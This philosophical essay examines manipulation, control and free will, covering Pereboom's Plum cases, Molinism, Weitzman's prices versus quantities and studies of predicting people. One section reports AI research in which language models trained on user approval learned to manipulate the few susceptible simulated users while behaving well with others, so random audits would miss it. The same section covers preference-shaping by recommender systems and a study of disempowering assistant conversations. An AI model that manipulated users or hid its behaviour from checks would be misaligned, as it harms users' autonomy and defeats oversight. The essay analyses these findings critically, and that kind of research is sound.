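Most people would say that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom argues that no difference between one story and the next could explain why Plum becomes responsible. In all of them, factors beyond his control determine what he decides. So if the button excuses Plum, ordinary determinism excuses him too. Pereboom doesn't think the manipulators' intentions matter, because Plum would be just as blameless if a machine formed by accident pressed the button.

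Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006) involves no interference with an existing person. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows enough about the present and the laws of nature to work out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. Ernie has excellent self-control, thinks the matter through and acts on his best judgment. If the way Diana made him means that he isn't free, and if his zygote doesn't differ in any way that matters from one that natural causes produced in the same universe, then nobody in a deterministic universe is free.

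### The hard line and the soft line

Michael McKenna takes what he calls a hard line. He accepts that the manipulated person and the ordinary one are alike, but denies that the manipulated one is clearly unfree. Someone who reads Pereboom's stories in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, may well think that Plum is responsible, or at least that it's an open question. If nothing relevant changes between the stories, the question is still open in the one where neuroscientists manipulate him at the press of a button. This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe when Plum would not have killed White without the manipulation.

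Soft-liners say that manipulation differs in a relevant way from ordinary determinism. McKenna thinks this is a poor strategy, because an opponent can keep redesigning the manipulation until the difference disappears. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* divides soft-line replies into two families. Some locate the difference in the manipulator. One such reply to Mele is that Ernie is carrying out Diana's plan, whereas nobody plans what people do in an ordinary deterministic world. Others ask whether the manipulation bypassed the person's own capacities for control over their mental life.

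*Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* considers cases in which something that isn't an agent, such as an accidental machine, changes a person. These cases are awkward for anyone who thinks the difference lies in the manipulator. Bypassing views can treat such changes the same way as changes made by a manipulator. Walden Two is harder for these views to explain, since a baby has few capacities to bypass.

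Experiments suggest that the details of the manipulation matter to most people. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) found that people hold someone less responsible for an act when another person manipulated them into it, especially when the manipulation bypassed the victim's mental states. Chandra Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), found that people's judgments depended largely on whether they thought the manipulation had corrupted the victim's information or left him acting against his deeper self. These findings weaken an argument that starts from what everyone finds obvious about the button, though they don't establish who is free. They also don't help much with the people of Walden Two, who could know all the facts and have no deeper self that objects.

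### Deciding through someone else

Buckareff's soft-line reply goes further than most, since he argues that Plum doesn't even decide to kill White when the neuroscientists press the button. He starts from a puzzle about what makes something an intentional action. A common answer is that the person's own beliefs and desires have to cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused what he wanted, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

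A causal chain can also go wrong by running through another person. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and decides, on one occasion, to stimulate the nerves that will carry them out. The person's arm moves as they intended, but whether it moved was up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks that Plum is in the same position. Plum intends to make a decision, and the neuroscientists ensure that he makes the one they want. Because they guide the process instead of him, the decision isn't his at all. Without the neuroscientists, Plum would guide his own deliberation even if determinism were true, because no one else's aims would be part of the chain.

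The comparison holds even if Plum and the neuroscientists don't want the same thing. In Buckareff's example, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist makes sure that she donates to some famine charity or other. The causal chain is still deviant. The chain wouldn't be deviant if Plum had a brain implant that merely replaced damaged tissue, because the implant would help him decide rather than get him to decide as someone else wished.

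The argument is convincing about Peacocke's case but less so about Pereboom's. The neuroscientists press their button before Plum starts to deliberate. If they then do nothing more, he still weighs the reasons himself, though with a stronger bias toward the selfish ones, and it seems odd to say that he decides nothing. They would be guiding him more fully if they stayed to correct his thinking. Buckareff could answer that they guaranteed the outcome in advance, but Diana also guarantees what Ernie does, and Buckareff leaves cases like hers open. He also allows that Pereboom could start his argument from the programmed Plum instead. The planners of Walden Two likewise do most of their work long before the residents choose anything, so deviant chains give little reason to deny that the residents' actions are their own.

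Whether or not any of the four Plums is free, they differ in how much anyone controls them. The neuroscientists with the button can make Plum commit a particular murder when they want. Those who program Plum in advance resemble Dennett's stone-thrower, and need Diana's foresight to be as sure of the result. A harsh community can expect to raise more murderers without knowing who they will be, which is aggregate control. Nobody controls the ordinary Plum, and an accidental machine doesn't control anyone either, because it doesn't want White dead. So someone could accept Pereboom's conclusion that none of the four is free and still have good reason to care which one they are.

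### Sour grapes

A controller can sometimes change what people want just by limiting their options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. Elster argued against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since people may want little because they have had few options.

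Suppose a controller closes the universities, and someone who ranked study first takes up music, their second choice. If their ranking stays the same, they will still miss studying and may look for another way to do it. If they come to think that study is dull, the controller no longer has to stop them from studying. They won't complain about the closure, and a survey will show that they are living the life they like best.

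Not every change of this kind is sour grapes. People can deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, and Elster thought this was compatible with autonomy. People also learn from experience. Someone who has lived in both a town and a village and prefers the village will probably still prefer it when flats in town get cheaper. The fox, by contrast, should want the grapes again once he can reach them. One way to test whether a want is adaptive is therefore to reopen the option and see who takes it, although a person may by then be too old to start a degree or too used to music to bother.

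Elster doubted that rulers can usually produce resignation on purpose. People often resign themselves without anyone's help, and the fact that this suits those in power doesn't show that they caused it. This is a fair warning against always assuming that rulers planned their subjects' contentment. But Elster's doubt depends on rulers not understanding other people's minds very well, so it would be less reassuring about a controller who did.

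### Asking people what they think of their history

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a test for whether a desire is a person's own. It isn't if the person resisted the way the desire developed, or would have resisted had they paid attention to the process. The person must also be minimally rational, not be deceiving themselves, and be able to reflect without interference.

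The test gives sensible answers in easy cases. Someone who learns that they love the piano because their parents hid the television may well be grateful, and it would be strange to say that their love of music isn't their own. An employee will probably be resentful if she learns that she wants to stay in her job because her manager has been quietly telling her that nobody else would hire her. Rousseau's Émile is a harder case. He might laugh on learning why nobody was ever there to read his notes to him, but be less amused to learn that his tutor had planned everything else he ever wanted.

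Asking people whether they approve of how their desires were formed fails as a test when the controller has also shaped how they judge. Suppose the planners of Walden Two tell every eighteen-year-old exactly how they were raised, but have also taught them that the best upbringing is the one that makes people most contented. The young people examine the evidence carefully, find that they are very contented, and approve. Christman's rule against interference with reflection might not exclude this case, because the planners have supplied only the standard and could have made the young people better at reasoning than most of us are. If the young people were asked whether they approve of how they got that standard, they would have to answer using the same standard or another one from the same source.

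Ordinary parents shape their children's standards too, so shaping someone's standards can't be enough by itself to make their desires alien. But it does affect how much their approval counts as evidence. If the planners could just as easily have raised people to love rivalry and to approve of that, the residents would have approved whatever the planners did, and their approval is almost no evidence of whether the planners did well. Most children eventually meet teachers, friends and books that their parents didn't choose, and some come to reject their upbringing, so approval is better evidence when it comes from people who have had that chance.

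### Persuasion and preference change by AI systems

The manipulators philosophers imagine usually take over a whole mind, while real ones work on one decision at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* asks whether everyday manipulation is a partial form of the imagined kind, and notes that few people have explored this question. Research on AI offers some evidence about how much a system can influence people and whether anyone has to intend that influence.

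In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes the result more impressive than a change in survey answers. But that ratio doesn't show how much control a system has over any one person. If a canvasser won over two people in a hundred and an AI system won over six, the system would still have failed to persuade the other ninety-four. An appeal can also persuade people by giving them good reasons, and someone who donates today may still care about the same things next year.

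A system may also change what people want without being told to. Suppose a video service can show someone dramas, which they watch for 30 minutes a day, or angry political clips, which they watch for only 10. After ten days of clips, they acquire the taste and watch for 60 minutes a day. Over a 30-day month, they would watch 900 minutes of dramas or 1,300 minutes of clips. A system that learns to maximise monthly viewing will choose the clips, even though its designers never mentioned the viewer's tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues argue that standard AI training methods can reward such influence because they treat preferences as fixed. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve when it can change them, and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.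 Their difficulty is much like Christman's, since a person may approve of a change only because of the preferences it produced.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a related worry in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to get approval from simulated users, some of whom would give good ratings in response to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with almost everyone else, so someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. A language model simulated the users, and the experimenters decided how susceptible they were, so the study shows that this kind of training can reward manipulation but not how often this happens in real products.

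The best evidence on real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead the user to value judgments that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. For value judgments, the rate was about one in 2,100, or roughly 700 conversations in the sample. Some users asked Claude to judge whether a partner was treating them badly and accepted its verdict, or had it write messages that they then sent word for word. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over the period the researchers could compare.

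These figures measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used a model to classify the conversations. Counting conversations one at a time may miss slower changes. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a conceptual paper with no original data, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm from a warm and attentive chatbot usually develops over the course of the relationship. A single affirming reply looks harmless, but hundreds may lead a person to believe that anyone who disagrees doesn't care about them.

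Users gave higher ratings to conversations that Anthropic's researchers judged more likely to disempower the user. Most of these users hadn't considered how the assistant was influencing them, so their ratings aren't the informed judgments Christman had in mind. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would reward it for that influence, much as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users.

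## What prediction adds to control over conditions

The language models that learned to manipulate 2% of their simulated users were able to because they could tell which users would respond. This kind of knowledge makes every way of setting conditions more effective, including rules, prices, defaults and persuasion. If a controller knows enough, setting the conditions can produce exactly the same result as an order.

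### When a price does the work of an order

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman imagines a planner who wants a producer to make the right amount of something, such as clean air. Each extra unit brings a little less benefit than the last and costs a little more to make, so the best amount is reached when the next unit would cost as much as it is worth. The planner can order that amount, or it can announce a price equal to the cost of the last unit worth making and let the producer maximize its profit. The producer keeps going as long as another unit costs less than the price, so it stops at the same amount.

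The two methods come apart when the planner is unsure about costs. An order fixes the amount whatever the costs turn out to be, whereas a price lets the producer make more when costs are low and less when they are high. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price over the order is:

advantage = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. B″ is how much the benefit of one more unit changes with each unit made, and it is negative because each unit adds less benefit than the one before. C″ is how much the marginal cost rises with each unit made. The formula is an approximation that works when the planner's uncertainty is fairly small.

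Suppose the price is 10, and marginal cost will turn out to be either 2 higher or 2 lower than the planner expects, with equal probability, so σ² is 4. If C″ is 2, the producer makes one unit fewer or one unit more than the planner would have ordered. If B″ is −1, the extra unit made when costs are low costs 9 and is worth 9.5, and the unit skipped when costs are high would have cost 11 and been worth 10.5. Setting the price therefore does better than ordering a quantity by 0.5 in both cases, which matches the formula.

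If B″ is −3, benefits fall faster. The extra unit still costs 9 but is worth only 8.5, and the skipped unit would have been worth 11.5, so the price does worse by 0.5. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it would be reckless to set a price and wait to see how many planes came.

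When σ² is 0, the advantage is zero whatever the other numbers are, because a planner who knows the costs gets the same amount with a price as with an order. The producer may still care which one the planner uses, because a price can leave it with a profit that an order might not.

A menu of options works similarly. In the earlier example of the building repairs, a firm that didn't know the cost did best to let its manager choose any sum up to a cap. If the firm knew that the repairs would cost £600,000, it could permit only that sum. But it could also set a cap of £600,000 and allow any smaller sum. The manager always wants to spend £100,000 more than the repairs need, so he would spend the full £600,000. He would have hundreds of thousands of sums to choose from, but the firm would have determined his choice as surely as if it had permitted only one.

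### What the equivalence requires

To control a person's action by setting conditions, the controller must know how the person would respond to each condition it might set. Hayek's lawmaker, who can't tell whom a rule will affect, doesn't know this. The controller also needs the power to set those conditions, and at least one of them must lead to the action it wants. Finally, it must choose the condition because of the response it predicts.

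Even with perfect knowledge, a planner may be unable to bring about some outcomes by controlling conditions. Weitzman mentions that there may be no price that produces certain levels of output. Suppose each extra unit costs less to make than the one before. The producer will make nothing at a low price and as much as it can at a high price, so no price will get it to stop at half capacity. A planner who wants half capacity can foresee this but still has to order the producer to make that amount.

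Prediction without influence over the conditions isn't control either. A woman who has eaten with the same friend for twenty years may know he will order the soup, but if she didn't write the menu, she has no control over his dinner. Suppose instead that she owns the restaurant and put soup on the menu because leeks were cheap. She knew he would order it and could have prevented it, but she wasn't deciding what he would eat. One way to check is to ask whether she would have changed the menu if she had expected him to order something else. If she would have taken the steak off to keep him from choosing it, then she did choose his dinner, even if she never had to change anything. Whether his choice is then free is a separate question.

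In the forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, the opening post argues that human control would be an illusion if a system could predict people better than they predict themselves and bring about any outcome it wanted. A commenter replies that such a system might know exactly what someone will decide without arranging for them to decide what it would prefer. Whether it did so would depend largely on how much it cared about small differences. A system that acted on every preference would arrange for a person to sip their water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 if that were better by a billionth of a percent. The reply seems right, but it means that people would decide when to sip their water only because the system chose to let them.

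### How predictable people are

The best-known test of whether anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Contestants used data from the first nine years to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. All 160 models they submitted performed poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

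A common score for such predictions is R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best scores in the Challenge at about 0.2 for several of the outcomes. At that score, the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. If guessing the average is typically off by 0.7 points for a child's grade, the best model is typically off by about 0.63.

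In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. These results suggest that the six outcomes were not just an unlucky selection.

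| Outcome at age 15 | R² | Reduction in typical error, compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Main caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 39% |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 38% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 | 1.5% |

Even the good scores seldom required a complex model. A teenager's sex and height at nine predicted their height at fifteen about as well as the winning model did. Cantrell and colleagues also found that outcomes about parents (median score 0.11) were easier to predict than outcomes about teenagers (0.02).

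Predictions that are poor for individuals can still be accurate for totals. A school district could know almost exactly how many pupils it will suspend next year but have little idea which ones.

Better methods might raise the scores. Cantrell and colleagues used standard techniques and have so far analysed only half of the families. They also mention a study by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register did, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. If this holds more widely, a controller could learn more by asking people about their plans than by collecting records on them, but people can decline to answer. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), however, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study and concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory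 prediction tasks* that many life outcomes will probably remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

These results are only a rough guide to what a controller could foresee. The contestants had to predict outcomes six years ahead without seeing or influencing anything that happened in between, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* attributes the low scores partly to shocks during those years that the data didn't record. A controller could watch for such shocks, prevent some of them, and often needs to predict only what someone will do next. Its task is harder in another way, because it has to know how people would respond to conditions they may never have faced. A model that predicts how a family will fare under existing conditions doesn't show what the family would do if someone changed them.

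Predicting the next choice in a laboratory game is a much narrower problem, and computers have become good at it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was better than existing models of cognition at predicting the choices of people whose data wasn't used in its training.

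In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) asked whether Centaur could also play the games itself as a person would. In one game, a player repeatedly picks between two options, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time. After 50 rounds, the odds swap. Suppose a player chooses left up to round 55 and right for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" will be wrong only once. If the same rule plays the game itself, starting with left, it will choose left in every round. Centaur showed a milder form of this weakness. When it had only its own earlier choices to go on, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted.

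This matters most to a controller that can't keep watching. A system like Centaur could help someone who sees each choice and adjusts the conditions before the next, like the pilot of a model aircraft. It would be less help to someone who has to set the conditions once and leave, because a wrong prediction about an early choice would spoil the later predictions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, makes a different objection, that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This is a serious objection if the aim is to explain the mind. A controller doesn't need the explanation as long as the predictions hold up, although an explanation might help it judge whether they will hold up under untried conditions.

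### Predicting people and steering them

A company that wants more accurate predictions can learn more about its customers, or it can make them easier to predict. A video platform, for instance, could reward creators for making every video much like the last, so that it knows who will watch the next one. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call this steering, and they proposed a measure of how much of it a firm can do:

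P = the largest value, over every action *f* that the firm could take, of the average over people *u* of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what a person does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action *f*, and "dist" is the distance between the two, measured, for example, in minutes of viewing. E is the expected value, used because people's responses vary by chance. P is the firm's performative power.

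Suppose a platform could change its recommendations so that half of its viewers watched 20 minutes more a day and the other half 20 minutes less. Total viewing wouldn't change, but the platform's performative power would be at least 20 minutes, because the measure doesn't let individual increases and decreases cancel out. It also counts changes that the firm neither wanted nor foresaw. A platform that scrambled its recommendations at random might have a large effect on everyone's viewing without being able to get anyone to watch anything in particular.

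Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering people's behaviour, so it does nearly as well by predicting their existing behaviour. In their model, a monopoly has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to each user, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power on real search engines. The background was the European Commission's €2.42 billion fine on Google's parent company for favouring its own shopping service in search results. For five months, 85 people used a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results before the page appeared. When it swapped Google's top two results, the share of clicks on the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result to third place reduced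 its clicks by more than half.

The order of the results changed the chance of a click on the top one by 19 percentage points. That is about half the effect of the pension default, and far more than the average nudge in the official trials. The participants were people the researchers had approached personally, so others might respond differently. The extension also swapped only results that Google already ranked near the top, and people who click on the second-best page when it comes first might not click on a useless one.

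Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. So a search engine that predicts a result will get the most clicks can help make that true by putting it first. The result itself also mattered, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

### When people learn the prediction

People can also make a prediction come true by acting on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing financial options, which became more accurate as traders relied on it. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative stability" for the point at which a prediction fits the outcomes that result from acting on it.

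A prediction can defeat itself too. If a friend tells someone that he is sure to order the soup, he may order the steak to prove the friend wrong. But in 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon showed that it is often possible to forecast an election accurately even if voters hear the forecast first.

Suppose a candidate would get 62% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. She loses two points for every ten points by which a forecast puts her above 50%, because complacent supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 62%, she gets 59.6%, and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 60%, she loses two points and gets 60%.

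Simon's argument works for other numbers too, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must match the result.

Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if published. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they take out their money and it fails. If they believe a forecast that it will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. A forecaster whom everyone trusts can then decide what happens to the bank by choosing which accurate forecast to publish.

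A single contrary diner doesn't meet Simon's requirement, because his choice flips between soup and steak. If his friend tells him which dish she thinks he will order, he will order the other one, so no prediction she announces can be right. But she can write her prediction on paper and show it to him after he has ordered. If she wants him to have the soup, she can tell him he is bound to choose the steak. Someone who knows he is contrary can control him as easily as they can control other people. Defying predictions protects him only if he finds out what she really expects, so people have a reason to want access to the predictions others make about them.

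### Chaos and resistance

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow until they dominate. If human affairs are also chaotic, even a very well-informed controller may be unable to predict far ahead. Suppose errors in a controller's picture of a town double every week. Measuring everything a thousand times more accurately would then let it predict only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. One commenter in the forum discussion suggests that chaos might put some coordination problems beyond the control of any finite intelligence.

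That may be true of plans that have to run for years without adjustment, but a controller that can step in every week needs only a week's foresight. Weitzman similarly argues that if planners could revise their instructions continually and producers responded at once, his comparison of prices and orders would no longer matter. Sensitivity to small differences can also help a controller that sees the situation clearly, since a slight push at the right moment may be enough to change the outcome.

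People may also resist someone who controls them, especially if that person uses threats or punishment. They may escape, attack the controller or quietly refuse to cooperate. Skinner introduced the term "countercontrol" for this in 1953. If a teacher threatens a pupil with detention, for example, the pupil may threaten to make a serious allegation, and the teacher may back down. Researchers have done little systematic work on how often countercontrol happens. The planners of Walden Two used rewards to avoid provoking it, and people are also unlikely to resist control they haven't noticed.

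Countercontrol can work even when it is fully predictable. Suppose the workers at a factory will certainly strike if their employer cuts their pay by more than 5%. An employer who can predict this perfectly won't make a larger cut, so the workers never have to strike. Their predictability protects them by making the threat credible. But it also lets the employer safely cut the full 5%, when an employer unsure of their limit might have stopped at 2%.

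## Whether a predicted and arranged choice can be free

An employer who knows exactly how large a pay cut his workers will accept can count on them to keep working, and they do so of their own accord. Theologians have long asked whether people can act freely when someone has foreseen their choice and arranged for them to make it. In their version, the controller is God, whose predictions are never wrong. Many Christians have believed that God directs everything that happens and that people are to blame for their sins, but it is hard to see how both could be true.

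The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina published an answer to this question in 1588. Adams (1991) tries to refute Molina's theory in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, but ranks it among the most brilliant in the history of philosophical theology.

### Governing by choosing the circumstances

Molina took what philosophers now call a libertarian view of free will, on which nothing outside a person, including God, determines what they freely choose. He also thought God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Philosophers use the term "counterfactual of freedom" for a statement about what someone would freely do in a given situation, such as "If a serpent tempted Eve, she would sin."

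Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, sets out God's knowledge in four steps, which are in order of explanation and don't happen one after another in time:

1. God knows all the necessary truths, such as those of mathematics.
2. God knows the counterfactuals of freedom. Molina called this "middle knowledge".
3. God decides what to create, and therefore which circumstances people will face.
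4. God knows everything that actually happens.

Unlike the truths of mathematics, the counterfactuals could have been different, but God doesn't make them true. If God did, God would be making people's actions follow from their circumstances, and those actions wouldn't be free. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, compares the counterfactuals to a hand of cards that nobody in particular dealt, and God's governing to deciding how to play it.

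If Eve would give in to a serpent but not to a toad, God can get her to resist by sending the toad, without interfering with her will. Adams remarks that someone who knew how everyone would respond to every combination of incentives probably wouldn't need to be all-powerful to become "emperor of the world".

Knowing what people will do is much less useful than knowing what they would do in different circumstances. Fischer (2009) points out in *More on Molinism* that if God knew only what people will in fact do, their actions would already be given, which seems to leave God little means of governing. For example, if God knows only that Eve will sin, it is too late to arrange circumstances in which she wouldn't.

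### Acts that God could not arrange

Even on Molina's theory, God can't get Eve to resist freely by choosing between the two animals if she would give in to both. Bergmann therefore defines God's full control as the ability to bring about any free act that someone would perform in some circumstances they could be in. No other free acts ever occur.

Molinists disagree about how much this limit matters. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 1974 that every person God could create might do wrong at least once, whatever world God put them in. In that case, even an all-powerful God couldn't create free people who never did wrong, which would help explain why there is evil. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit of the generation after Molina, thought God could obtain almost any free act and found the opposite view "incredible".

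Plantinga and Suárez may not be as far apart as they seem, because a pattern of acts is harder to obtain than a single one. Suppose God can put Curley, a man in one of Plantinga's examples, in any of ten situations where someone offers him a bribe, and whether he would refuse in each is like a separate coin toss. The chance that he would take the bribe in all ten is only about one in a thousand. But if God wants good behaviour on a thousand occasions like this, the chance that God cannot obtain it on at least one of them is about 62%. That figure would fall sharply if God had more situations to choose from on each occasion.

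Plantinga's extreme case is disputed. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* argues that, on the standard version of Molinism, there are two morally perfect worlds such that God must be able to create at least one of them.

Rubio describes a limit that would be worse for God. Suppose that each possible person would live one particular life, down to the last detail, if God created them. God could then choose only whom to create, and even that choice would be restricted, because if Smith's life includes a conversation with Jones, God can't create Smith without Jones. Rubio calls this kind of situation "providential collapse" and argues that Molinists can't easily rule it out. God would know exactly how everyone would respond but would have very little control, because most changes to the conditions would make no difference. Rubio adds that even infinitely many worlds to choose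 from wouldn't help much if they differed only in details such as how many stars they contained.

### Adams's argument

Adams argues that if God governs in Molina's way, nobody is free. He relies on the idea that one fact can be prior to another in the order of explanation, whether or not it comes earlier in time. Applied to Eve, his argument runs as follows:

1. If Molinism is true, the counterfactuals about Eve are prior to God's decision to create her, because God takes them into account in making it.
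2. God's decision to create Eve is prior to her existence.
3. Eve's existence is prior to all her choices and actions.
4. If A is prior to B, and B is prior to C, then A is prior to C.
5. So the counterfactuals about Eve are prior to everything she chooses and does.
6. If Eve freely sins when the serpent tempts her, one of these counterfactuals says that she would, and this is inconsistent with her refraining.
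7. Someone acts freely only if nothing prior to their choosing and acting in that situation is inconsistent with their refraining.
8. So if Molinism is true, Eve does not sin freely, and neither does anyone else.

Adams considers step 7 the easiest to dispute. According to this step, nothing that comes before a free act in the order of explanation can rule out the alternative. A Molinist might accept only that a free act must help explain any truth that rules out the alternative. Eve's sin and the truth of the counterfactual would then help explain each other. Adams finds this implausible because it's hard to see how Eve's act could help explain something that God took into account in deciding whether she would exist.

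The philosopher Thomas Flint, a leading defender of Molinism, attacked step 7 with a story about a man called Cuthbert, who is deciding whether to buy an iguana. God has set up a mechanism that will make him buy it if and only if he doesn't decide to do so himself. Cuthbert decides to buy the iguana, so the mechanism never does anything. He seems to have bought it freely, even though God had already made sure that he would.

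### Eve's sin on a graph

In *Molinism*, Climenhaga and Rubio (2021) offer a version of the argument that allows Cuthbert to be free. They represent facts as points on a graph, with an arrow from each fact to those it directly influences. No chain of arrows leads back to the fact it started from, because nothing can explain itself.

They then say that a set of facts fully explains an act when the facts are all upstream of the act and together guarantee it, and nothing further upstream influences the act except through them.

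On the Molinist graph, the counterfactuals influence what God knows, which influences what God creates, which influences Eve's circumstances and, through them, what she does. God's creation puts her in front of the serpent, and one of the counterfactuals is that she would sin there. Together these two facts guarantee that she sins, and both are upstream of her doing so. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that these facts, along with anything else that influences both them and her act, fully explain what she does. The same goes for any thinking she did beforehand.

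The argument requires only that the counterfactual about what Eve would do come before her choice in the order of explanation, and it does, because God consulted it before deciding where to put her. A Molinist might object that the counterfactual only describes what Eve would do and doesn't cause her to do it, but the argument doesn't depend on its causing her choice.

Climenhaga and Rubio's other premise is that people don't act freely if the same facts fully explain both their act and everything they did that influenced it. This doesn't rule out that Cuthbert acted freely, because the mechanism guaranteed his purchase but not his decision. It does imply that Professor Plum doesn't act freely when the neuroscientists' button fully explains both his decision to kill Ms. White and the killing.

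They also change Plum's story so that he knows what the neuroscientists can do and, worried that he'll lose his nerve, anonymously leaves them a large sum of money and instructions to press the button. He seems responsible for White's death, because paying them was his own doing and nothing else fully explains it. A person who freely arranges for others to produce a choice in them can therefore be responsible for that choice.

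One could reply that the counterfactuals are true because of Eve's own nature, so her sin still comes from her. Climenhaga and Rubio answer that the relevant facts about her nature could have been different and that she did nothing to bring them about, so her sin would be a matter of luck. This is a good answer to a libertarian, though it may not trouble someone who thinks we all start with a nature we didn't choose.

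### Foreknowledge that depends on the act

Suppose instead that God knows Eve will sin because she will sin, somewhat as a spectator knows a player has scored because he sees it. God can't be mistaken, so God's knowledge still guarantees that she sins. But that knowledge depends on her act, and nothing her act depends on guarantees what she does, so the argument doesn't apply.

God also can't use this knowledge to decide whether to send the serpent, because the knowledge would then help explain the act that explains it. Climenhaga and Rubio therefore think foreknowledge is harmless as long as it doesn't help explain what God foreknows. God might still be able to use it for other purposes, such as having clothes ready for Eve afterwards, although they say this raises complicated questions.

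The argument also doesn't apply to a controller who is only nearly certain of the outcome. Suppose God knows that Eve has a 99.9% chance of giving in if the serpent tempts her and a 0.1% chance if the toad does. Nothing before her choice guarantees what she will do, so a libertarian can call it free. Yet God can choose the tempter and get the result God wants 999 times in 1,000. Making the prediction slightly less than perfect may matter a great deal to whether Eve is free, but it barely reduces God's control over her.

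Open theists deny that God knows in advance what people will freely do. Bergmann argues that their God would still know everyone's motives, weaknesses and history, and could arrange people's surroundings as a parent or a con artist does, but far more skilfully.

### Zimmerman's objection

Dean Zimmerman, an open theist, thinks Molinism would allow God too much control. In a 2009 paper, he imagined specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang. If counterfactuals of freedom can combine in any way, then perhaps Eve would sin if God had arranged the specks in one pattern and resist if God had arranged them in another. There might even be a world in which God could, by rearranging the specks, get anyone to do anything open to them.

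The dust makes the story harder to believe. Bergmann replies that a circumstance can matter to what someone would freely do only if it is part of their mental state or can affect it, and the dust meets neither condition. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Molinism* agrees with the philosopher William Lane Craig that Molinists don't have to let counterfactuals combine as freely as Zimmerman assumes, but adds that they should say which combinations they do allow.

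Bergmann acknowledges that the objection does not depend on the dust, since God could use things that Eve would notice. Zimmerman is tempted to say that part of what being free means is not being under another's complete control, but he admits, "I do not see how to prove this."

Flint used this admission against Zimmerman in 2015. He wrote that Zimmerman had given no argument that such control is inconsistent with freedom, and that his stories shouldn't sway anyone well informed and undecided. Flint is right that the proof is missing, but Molinists haven't proved that someone under complete control can be free either, so the lack of a proof doesn't favour them.

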